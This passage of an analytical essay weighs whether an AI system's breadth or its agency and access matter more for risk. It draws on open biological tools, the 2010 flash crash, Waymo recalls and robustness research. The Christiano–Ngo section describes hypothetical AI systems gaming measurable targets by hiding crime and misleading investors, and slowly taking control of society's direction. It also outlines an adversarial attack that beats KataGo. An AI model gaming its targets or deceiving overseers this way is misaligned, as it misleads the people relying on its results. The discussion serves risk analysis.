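Access may matter more than breadth. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account, but it can't take back a model people have already downloaded. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The analysts assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. That percentage is based on a small number of tools, so it may not hold for the whole field. Still, as BISI's *International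 AI Safety Report 2026* points out, safeguards on the leading general models don't affect open tools already in circulation.

The European Union's AI Act shows how a law based on breadth can miss a narrow hazard. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including help with biological weapons, but only for general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality" and be competent at a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify whether many tasks within one science would qualify. The European Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether training used more than 10²³ calculations and whether the model can generate language, with both required.

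Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, point out that ESM3's training used about ten times that many calculations, but that the model generates proteins rather than sentences. It therefore seems to escape these duties. One of the Act's annexes lists biological sequences among the things to consider when judging systemic risk, but only models that pass the test for generality are judged for that risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

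### A general model that only answers questions

A chatbot without tools has far more abilities than ESM3 but can act only through the people who read its answers. Its breadth mostly affects who can benefit from it. A protein model like ESM3 is of little use to people who don't know what to ask it, whereas a chatbot can help them work that out. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that language models could troubleshoot virology laboratory procedures better than 94% of the experts tested. AI companies added safeguards to their most capable models even though the evidence of real-world danger was incomplete.

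A chatbot with no goals of its own can still pose this problem, because a user can supply them. But a model that can act on those goals lets one person do more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a computer intrusion, which an AI developer reported in November 2025, where the attackers' models did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions. With a model that could only answer questions, the attackers would have had to carry out every step themselves.

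Rating each system separately can also miss a danger that comes from combining them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the concern that general agents may lower the expertise people need to use specialised biological tools. In that case the narrow tool would supply the specialist skill, and the general agent would provide the knowledge of how to use it.

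### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a simple program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the regulators' account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

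Trading volume is usually a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb. That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and resell within seconds, raised the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, without adding anyone who wanted to keep them. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling more, CNNMoney (2010) reported.

A simplified model shows how this can get out of hand. Let V be the total volume in a given minute and B the volume that has nothing to do with the program. If traders resell each of the program's contracts m times within the next minute, then

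$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,(1+m)\,V_t$$

If buyers keep what they buy, m is 0 and the volume settles at about 1.1 times B. If they resell each contract five times, it settles at about 2.2 times B, so the program sells twice as fast even though nobody new wants to buy. With more than about ten resales, volume and selling both grow without limit. These values of m are invented, but they show why the same rule could work on a quiet day and fail when traders are rapidly reselling to each other.

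The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of that size. By 2:45 p.m., buy orders for E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in E-minis for five seconds, after which their price stabilised and began to recover. But the sell-off had already spread to ordinary shares, some of which kept falling after the pause. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m.

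The selling program had a very narrow task and used no information except trading volume. It could do so much damage because it was fast and had direct access to a market full of other fast programs. Those programs don't seem to have malfunctioned either, since Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading didn't change when prices fell. A general system might have detected that buyers were disappearing, but a minimum price would also have stopped the program from selling into a collapse and would have been much simpler to add.

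The five-second pause worked because it didn't depend on anyone understanding the cause of this failure. People would have been far too slow to correct it by working out what was wrong. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released final findings on 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

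### Steering by what is easy to measure

A recommendation system that picks posts for a social media feed can do harm slowly. Its operator might train it to get clicks because they are much easier to measure than whether people end up better informed. No single choice of post matters much. But if a feed wasted one extra minute a day for each of a billion users, no user would lose enough time to complain, yet together they would lose about 1,900 years every day.

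In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how a similar problem could affect a whole society. He argues that trial and error is good at producing AI that achieves easily measured results, and much worse at producing AI that achieves what people actually want. A police force's AI might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and an investor's AI advisers might create the impression that the money was doing good. People now shape society by thinking and talking about the future they want. As AI reasoning improved, human reasoning would have less and less influence, until systems pursuing measurable targets had most of the control over society's direction.

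Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, took this to be a story about narrow systems without agency, and *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* similarly took it to be about "special-purpose AI". Ngo doubted that such systems could cause a catastrophe. To keep crime hidden for years, the police force's AI would also have to stop surveys and academic studies from revealing it, and overcome everyone who objected. Ngo thought this would take reasoning about as powerful and general as a human's, and that a system capable of it would be a misaligned agent. He also expected people to restrict any technology that was doing unprecedented harm, and thought narrow AI would help them steer society by improving search, translation and scientific research.

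Christiano replied that he had in mind systems that understand the world in detail, and hadn't meant to suggest they were narrow or lacked agency. People do the trial and error, choosing between systems by their results without understanding how the systems work. He agreed that AI would bring people great benefits, but thought human reasoning would still lose influence relative to automated reasoning. He also accepted that AI without agency isn't a concern, provided "agentic" covers everything that steers the future.

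Ngo then asked about Facebook's news feed, which he saw as weakly steering society towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano thought it steered the world roughly as a toaster steers it towards more toast. Making a toaster better at toasting doesn't give it influence over anything else, and improving the feed wouldn't necessarily make it better at polarising people. He was more concerned about A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that scores best. With more users and longer tests, this process could start to select versions that raised their scores by changing society.

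By the end, Ngo no longer fully endorsed his original criticism and was much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument. They still disagreed about whether people would notice the problem. Developers train AI on quick, cheap measurements, such as this week's crime reports, but can judge it by slower, more expensive ones, such as a survey of residents a year later. Ngo argued that a system trained on the reports would have had little practice at fooling the survey. Christiano expected developers to keep whichever systems did well on the survey, making it another target. He also thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of year-long plans to train on.

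Neither had experiments that could settle this, and Christiano granted that his story was probably unrealistic in several ways. In the comments under his original post, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Ngo's point about restricting harmful technology is strongest while people still have the power to restrict it. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano argued that they would eventually lose that power, because almost every actor in the world would be an AI system that didn't want the changes reversed. But a system that wants to prevent something is an agent, so this reply doesn't show that a news feed could cause a catastrophe.

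The exchange therefore supports the view that agency matters more than breadth, though the two may be hard to separate. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo explains that a system in a narrow domain can memorise rules of thumb, whereas one that has to act over long periods or in many environments needs something more flexible. If so, breadth is at least a warning sign that a system could carry out plans lasting months, though it might not be a reliable one. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he observes that AI has met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people expected.

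### Harm with a known shape

People who think breadth does matter can accept that narrow systems sometimes do great harm. They reply that misusing a narrow tool takes a person with bad intentions, whom others may be able to deter or catch, and that people can predict the kind of harm and plan for it. A protein model can contribute to harm only through the proteins it designs, so its developers know which specialists to consult and what to test. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* follows earlier work that assessed such tools' potential for misuse. Nobody could write tests that covered everything a general agent with a browser might do.

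The response to the flash crash is a good example of such planning. In testimony that month, the SEC described a proposal from stock exchanges and the industry's own regulator to pause trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by more than 10% in the previous five. The exchanges and the regulator didn't have to predict what would cause the next crash, because they knew it would show up in prices.

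Breadth also gives a system more chances to be dangerous. Suppose there are ten dangerous fields and a general system has an independent 10% chance of being superhuman in each. The chance that it's superhuman in at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for a specialist in one of those fields. The chances wouldn't be independent in practice, but Transformer's argument about a single dangerous skill gives some reason to worry about systems with many skills.

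The point about bad intentions doesn't apply to every narrow system. The mutual fund company in the flash crash was only trying to protect its existing investments, although prosecutors later charged a trader with manipulating the market around that time. A news feed can waste people's time without anyone wishing them harm. The point about planning is more convincing, although a plan helps only if someone can carry it out. Regulators could pause a market because all E-mini trades go through one exchange, but nobody can similarly stop software that thousands of people have downloaded. Breadth is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a system can do, though it is more useful for judging how hard that harm is to prepare for.

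All these positions depend on whether breadth reduces failures in unfamiliar situations and whether it makes the remaining failures worse. Dietterich and Koopman's case for broad knowledge depends on breadth reducing failures, and it is weaker if broad models are just as confidently wrong about things they haven't seen before. MIRI's case against general systems depends on the remaining failures being worse because broader systems would be better at pursuing a wrong goal and hiding it. Those who would rather measure domain, agency, reach and access expect breadth to affect the harm much less among systems that are alike in these respects.

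## Robotaxis as a test of narrow systems in an open environment

Driverless taxis are probably the best test of how a narrow system performs in an open environment. They do one job, on public roads, among people who never agreed to be part of a test. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs thousands of them, so even rare situations come up fairly often. Their failures are also unusually well documented, because American car companies have to explain each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which publishes the reports. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, and the cars can often stay in service in the meantime.

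Waymo's recalls tend to cover its whole driverless fleet, so we can also use them to track the fleet's growth. The company recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), and about ten times as many in November 2026.

### One job, broader training

A robotaxi is narrow in its goal and permitted use, since it only takes passengers to addresses inside an approved area. Its training is less narrow than it used to be. In December 2025, Waymo described a driving model that it had partly trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to help with rare scenes such as a burning car on the road. Some of what the car's software has learned therefore comes from text and pictures unrelated to driving.

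This makes robotaxis a good test of narrow goals and narrow use, but a poor test of narrow training. If a car handles a strange scene well, its broad training may be part of the reason, and if it handles one badly, we can't simply blame a lack of general knowledge.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm (a folding stop sign) is extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then set off again too early.

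The cause was a conflict between two rules, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were supposed to wait for a stopped school bus, but also to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The conflict caused no known trouble until an update, which Waymo rolled out widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus, and moved the car forward to clear the way.

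In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations for the fault but no collisions. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

The incidents continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 illegal passes, one of them while a student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five came after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining others from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*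 (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA knew about had happened after the fix. Waymo responded that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The fix clearly didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came afterwards. The faulty update was on the road for about two months, whereas roughly nine months of school passed between the fix and the inquiry. If the monthly number of incidents had fallen by three-quarters, most of the total could still have come after the fix. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA treats the total as confidential.

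This failure differs from that of Dietterich's insect classifier, which had no way to represent a leaf. The car recognised the bus and at first responded correctly, but it went wrong because its software gave too much weight to a rule about courtesy, when the reason for waiting was that a child might be in the road.

### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit (Quartz, 2026). The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car and drove in. Nobody was hurt, though a car can lose control in deep water.

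Again, the car had detected the hazard, so a better novelty detector wouldn't have been enough without a better response. Slowing down is reasonable for a large puddle but useless for a flood, and if the car stops on a fast road, another driver may hit it from behind.

Waymo restricted its service on the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It then recalled all 3,791 affected vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

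### Closed lanes and police officers

Waymo had more persistent trouble with roadworks on freeways. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix six times drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

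Waymo restricted freeway driving again and issued a recall. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

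On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to overtake police who were running a "traffic break" on a freeway in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, so that people can safely clear debris or an accident ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by this manoeuvre after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police car anyway, since an officer weaving across the road with flashing lights probably doesn't want to be overtaken. Hogan relied on the same kind of common sense that Koopman used with the dog on an invisible leash, which is good evidence that driving takes more than knowledge of driving.

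California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

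On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no permanent fix yet. The other concerns junctions where a person is directing traffic. A car followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would assume that an officer who disappears behind a van is still there and still wants the car to wait. Waymo finished updating the software for the second problem on 6 November.

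Any engineer would list roadworks, school buses and police officers as hazards, and Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' response to two of them. But the engineers missed a particular version of each hazard, or the way it interacted with another rule. This makes it harder to estimate how many surprises remain. The Good-Turing estimate depends on the number of situations that have appeared only once, but the Phoenix ramps, the Bay Area cones and the closures in November could count as three types of situation or one. If we count them as one, construction zones look like a problem Waymo had already seen and fixed by the summer.

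### Stopping in the wrong place

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at the dark junctions and stayed there, blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. There were so many requests at once that the replies were delayed.

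Suppose ten remote workers take 30 seconds to answer each request, so they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, five requests arrive each minute and no car waits long. If a power cut raises this to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait another ten minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented, but a fallback that works for each car separately can fail in this way when many cars need it at once.

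Each car had acted cautiously. Other drivers can get around a single stopped taxi, but dozens of them at junctions without lights can hold up ambulances and fire engines. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help. That would shorten the queue, but the cars would make more decisions without the human check that Waymo had wanted in that situation.

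### Narrowing the conditions after a failure

Waymo often responded to a failure by reducing where or when its cars could drive, before it had worked out how to make them drive better.

| Situation | Did the car recognise the hazard? | Waymo's first remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | Yes | New software |
| Flooded road | Yes | Avoid risky roads in risky weather |
| Freeway construction, April and May | Not always | Restrict freeway driving |
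| Dark traffic lights | Yes | Suspend the service |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | Not always | Stop freeway rides |

Safety engineers recommend this kind of restriction, and it can work very quickly. Waymo owns the cars, so it could impose the restriction on the day of the incident without having to persuade thousands of drivers to stay off flooded roads.

Restrictions work best when someone can predict the hazard. Waymo can get a weather forecast, and road authorities can tell it about planned construction, but police traffic breaks have no published schedule. Waymo can avoid every traffic break only by staying off freeways altogether, which it is doing for now. The company also has a commercial reason to reopen freeways, so the restriction protects people only until someone decides that the new software is good enough, and in June that decision was premature.

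### One flaw in thousands of cars

Waymo's cars run the same software, so they tend to share the same flaws. Human drivers have bad habits too, but they don't all develop the same one at the same time. The faulty school bus update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the company finished replacing it 56 days after the first known incident. With about 3,000 cars on the road, those 56 days equal roughly 470 years of driving for a single car.

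Shared flaws may not change the average number of accidents, but they make the worst case much worse. Suppose 4,000 human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of mishandling a certain situation. If all of them encounter it, about 40 will get it wrong, and the number will nearly always be between 28 and 52. Now suppose 4,000 robotaxis run one program, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that makes every car get the situation wrong. The average is still 40, but there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of 4,000.

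Real flaws are less uniform than this, since a car's exact position, speed and view also matter. The worst case requires many cars to meet the same situation before anyone can intervene. A city-wide power cut can cause this, but a deep flood on one road usually can't. The seven cars that drove between the cones on 18 May are an intermediate case, because they entered construction zones on the same day but no car's failure depended on another's.

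The advantage of shared software is that the company can correct every car at once. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, whereas a person who learns not to pass a school bus doesn't teach other drivers the same lesson. Waymo also has far more experience to learn from than any individual driver. But an update helps only if it fixes the problem, and each one can introduce another shared flaw, as the September update did.

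### Fewer crashes on average

Despite these strange failures, Waymo's cars may still be much safer than human drivers. Potter reports that, according to the company, they have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. These figures cover "rider-only" miles, driven without a human specialist behind the wheel.

Potter doesn't give the mileage or the method, and both are important. Serious crashes are rare, so a percentage can depend on very few of them. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had one, the reduction would be 95%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction would run from about 72% to nearly 100%. With five crashes instead of an expected 100, the reduction would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 88% to 98%.

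The human crash data also has to be comparable. City streets have more crashes per mile than freeways, and people don't report every minor crash to the police. In its earlier comparisons, Waymo used police records from the areas where it operates and adjusted them for unreported crashes. The method is reasonable, but it leaves the company many choices about what to adjust and by how much.

Still, the claimed reductions are large enough that even substantial errors wouldn't erase them. If Waymo's estimate of the human injury crash rate were twice as high as it should be, the true reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. The estimate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the advantage. An error of that size seems unlikely, so the cars probably do cause fewer injuries per mile in the conditions where they operate. The data don't show whether they would be safer in conditions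 the fleet avoids, such as flooded roads and freeways.

We know less about deaths because they are much rarer than injuries. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatality rate is low, and any fatal crash would increase that distance.

Koopman raises a different objection, that a lower average isn't enough if robotaxis move risk from some people to others. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance, two of them in construction zones, and robotaxis injure 18 over the same distance, ten of them in construction zones. Total injuries fall by 82%, but people who work on the roads are five times as likely to get hurt. These numbers are invented, and Waymo reported no collisions in the recent freeway closures, but an overall injury rate can't rule out such a shift.

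Crash statistics also leave out mistakes that don't cause a crash. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone adds a few safe miles to the record. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). That crash counts against Waymo even if a careful human driver would have hit the child too, whereas driving past a school bus while a student is in the road doesn't count at all. Regulators need records of both crashes and near misses. The crash rate is better for judging how much harm the cars have done so far, and near misses give earlier warning of future harm.

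A system can therefore be safer than people on average and still do things that no sensible person would do. Robotaxis don't get drunk, fall asleep or look at their phones, and avoiding these mistakes can prevent far more injuries than their strange failures cause. The cars are brittle, but replacing them with human drivers wouldn't necessarily make the roads safer.

### Failures that stayed on the road

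None of these failures spread beyond the road. A Waymo car that drove into a construction zone could have killed someone, but it couldn't empty a bank account or break into its regulator's computers. The cars also didn't resist correction. When California banned them from freeways, Waymo kept them off by changing where they were allowed to go. The failures were also fairly easy to see. A school district could count the cars that passed its buses, and another driver filmed the car that tried to overtake the police.

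These are the local, visible failures that people worried about general systems expect from narrow ones. But the failures are local and visible in large part because the cars control so little, rather than because they are competent only at driving. A general model that could control only a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake would have no more access to a bank account than a robotaxi does. And a robotaxi with permission to make payments or change its own maps could do harm away from the road even if it were still competent only at driving.

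## Does broad training make systems more robust to the unfamiliar

Nobody has tested a general system on the same roads as Waymo's cars, so we can't tell from the cars' record whether broader training would have prevented their mistakes. A fair test would give a narrow and a general system the same task and the same change in conditions. It would also have to account for any difference in how well they performed before the change.

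### Allowing for a head start

Taori, Dave and colleagues use two imaginary image classifiers to explain the problem. The first correctly labels 80% of familiar test photographs and 75% of a new set, while the second labels 90% and 76%. The second does slightly better on the new photographs, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

In Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, the solution is a quantity called *effective robustness*:

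$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

Here f is the model, and the two accuracies are its scores on the new and familiar photographs. The function β gives the score we would expect on the new photographs from an ordinary model with the same accuracy on the familiar ones. Researchers find β by testing many ordinary models and fitting a line to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On this scale, an improvement from 50% to 67% counts about as much as one from 80% to 89%, because both double the odds.

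Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy on familiar photographs usually score 68% on the new ones, and those with 90% usually score 83%. The first classifier then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second has 76 − 83 = −7 points. The first does better on the new photographs than we would expect from its accuracy on familiar ones.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 different conditions. One of the new test sets was ImageNetV2, which some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating the original test's procedure. A model's accuracy on the original test predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to make models robust helped little with naturally occurring changes in the images, even when they helped with artificial ones such as added noise.

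Only more diverse training data helped with several natural changes, and it didn't help much. A model trained on 11,000 categories of image instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness. Several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points. Even a huge dataset didn't guarantee a gain, since one model trained on Google's collection of 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

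High effective robustness doesn't necessarily make a model safer either. On a test with video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image did 6.7 points better than their accuracy on familiar images would predict. But those built on the ResNet-50 network design were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the frames than the same design without the special training.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

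KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, is about as good at one task as any narrow system. It learned mainly by playing against itself, and it normally plays far better than people. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers beat it with a second program, trained solely to defeat KataGo by playing against a frozen copy that couldn't learn from its losses.

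This adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds the ring of stones KataGo has formed. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger until it's too late. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It could win even when KataGo used up to ten million steps of search per move.

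The adversary is bad at ordinary Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* points out that amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in ordinary play, but only with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the head start gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. By contrast, an amateur who knew the ring trick could have beaten the original program without a head start.

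*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. For the second, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

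| Repair | Result against the original attack | Result against a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practise ring positions | Never lost | Lost 65% of games, with 4,096 steps of search per move |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Mostly won | Lost 81% of games, with 512 steps |
| Change the type of network | Still vulnerable | The original attack was enough |

KataGo needs only about 64 steps of search to play at a superhuman level, so these opponents weren't weakened. More search helped the first repaired version. With 65,536 steps, it lost only 27% of its games to the new attack, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. But after the developer added more positions in 2024, another attacker won 56% of its games against the updated version at that level of search.

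The new attacks also needed little computing power. The one that beat the program after nine rounds of defence used less than 5% of the computing power needed to train that program. It was still a ring attack, with the stones arranged slightly differently. A person who understands the original trick can easily defend against the variations, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately. Another attack exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

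The type of network can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only faces an equally strong opponent that plays the same way may never explore positions that both misjudge, so its training can lack variety even after millions of games.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) suggests that the problem isn't limited to Go. It tested self-taught programs in simplified poker and several other games, with an adversary choosing which of a program's available moves to remove. Within one family of poker games, the adversary had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in the smallest game (50 states) and 4.8 times in the largest (5,531 states). The programs didn't recover with further training.

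These experiments show that extreme skill at one task doesn't guarantee robustness, even in a closed world. They don't show that a broader system would do better, because nobody compared one with KataGo on equal terms. Image classifiers and language models also fail badly when someone searches for their weaknesses. A search for the worst possible position is a much harsher test than most accidents, because ordinary hazards such as bad weather aren't chosen to exploit a system's weaknesses.

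### Why CLIP lost less accuracy

Image recognition allows a more direct comparison of broad and narrow training. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web, while ImageNet models learn from photographs that people have sorted into fixed categories. Most ImageNet models lose 12 points of accuracy when tested on ImageNetV2 instead of the original ImageNet test set, whereas CLIP models lose 6. People do about equally well on both test sets, so CLIP eliminated roughly half of a gap that years of work on special training methods had barely reduced.

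CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible explanations for its robustness: the amount of training data, the variety of that data, language used during training, written prompts used during testing, and the training objective, which rewards a model for matching images with their captions.

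To isolate the effect of language on robustness, researchers collected the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model to match the photographs with this text and another to sort the same photographs into categories. The model trained on text was no more robust than the one trained on categories.

They also did the reverse, keeping varied images but removing most of the language. They trained a network on about 15 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without the captions. They then labeled pictures by searching the captions for category names, so a caption about the ruins of a church would produce the label "church". A model trained this way did about as well as one trained like CLIP. Earlier experiments had already shown that training on a random subset of the same images lowers a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness,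 which left variety as the main cause of that robustness.

The classifier trained on Flickr pictures had narrow competence despite its broad training, since it could only sort images into a fixed list of categories. A company can therefore get at least some of the robustness of broad training without deploying a general system that also writes code and sends emails. For example, a maker of delivery robots could collect pictures from many cities and seasons and still build a robot that only delivers parcels.

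Specialising a broadly trained model can undo some of its robustness. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that effective robustness falls almost continuously as developers fine-tune a model for a particular task. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a milder effect, in which even a little training on examples from one set of conditions slightly biased CLIP-based systems towards those conditions. A company that adapts a general model to its own hospital or warehouse should test it again on unfamiliar cases, because the model may have become less robust.

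The comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models also has a problem. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the usual measure relies on a single familiar test set, ImageNet, which is less familiar to a model trained on pictures from the web than to one trained on ImageNet. The web model may therefore score lower on ImageNet than its skill with web pictures would suggest. The baseline would then predict too low a score for it on ImageNetV2, making its effective robustness look better than it is.

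*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses a cleaner design, comparing models trained from scratch on one dataset with models that had broad training first. The dataset is then reasonably familiar to both kinds of model. Even so, the comparison measures robustness to only one particular change in conditions, and a model may perform well on sketches but badly on night-time photographs.

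A network's design can also make a real difference to robustness, alongside the variety of its training data. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced the usual image network in a CLIP-style model with a different design called Mamba. On one robustness test, the resulting model beat a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times as large. Averaged over five tests, however, its best version was only 2 points more accurate than the best transformer in the comparison, so the one striking result doesn't overturn the evidence for varied data.

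### Fewer surprises or better responses

Broad training could help by making a system better at handling unfamiliar cases or by making fewer cases unfamiliar. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 2% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, its overall error rate is 5.8%. If broader training reduces the share of unfamiliar cases to one in fifty, the error rate falls to about 2.8%, even though the system still gets 40% of unfamiliar cases wrong.

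The lower error rate is a real benefit, but it won't help with something that appears nowhere in the training data. Older tests often can't distinguish a model that handles unfamiliar inputs from one that has seen similar inputs in training. According to *LAION-C* (2025), the artificial distortions in a popular test, such as blur and the blocky patterns left by image compression, are already common in pictures from the web, so a high score might only mean that a model had seen many such pictures.

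The researchers therefore designed six new kinds of distortion that were unlikely to appear even in a web-sized dataset, and tested both models and people on them. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, whereas people had been more robust than models in earlier comparisons. This is good evidence that modern image models don't depend entirely on having seen each distortion before. However, the distortions were still artificial, and Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak guide to performance under natural ones.

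*OODBench* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested general models that handle both images and text, and all of them did significantly worse on the hard unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones. On one unfamiliar set, where guessing would be right half the time, LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 47.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 54.9%. These are small models by current standards, but the researchers argue that making a model larger doesn't naturally remove the problem.

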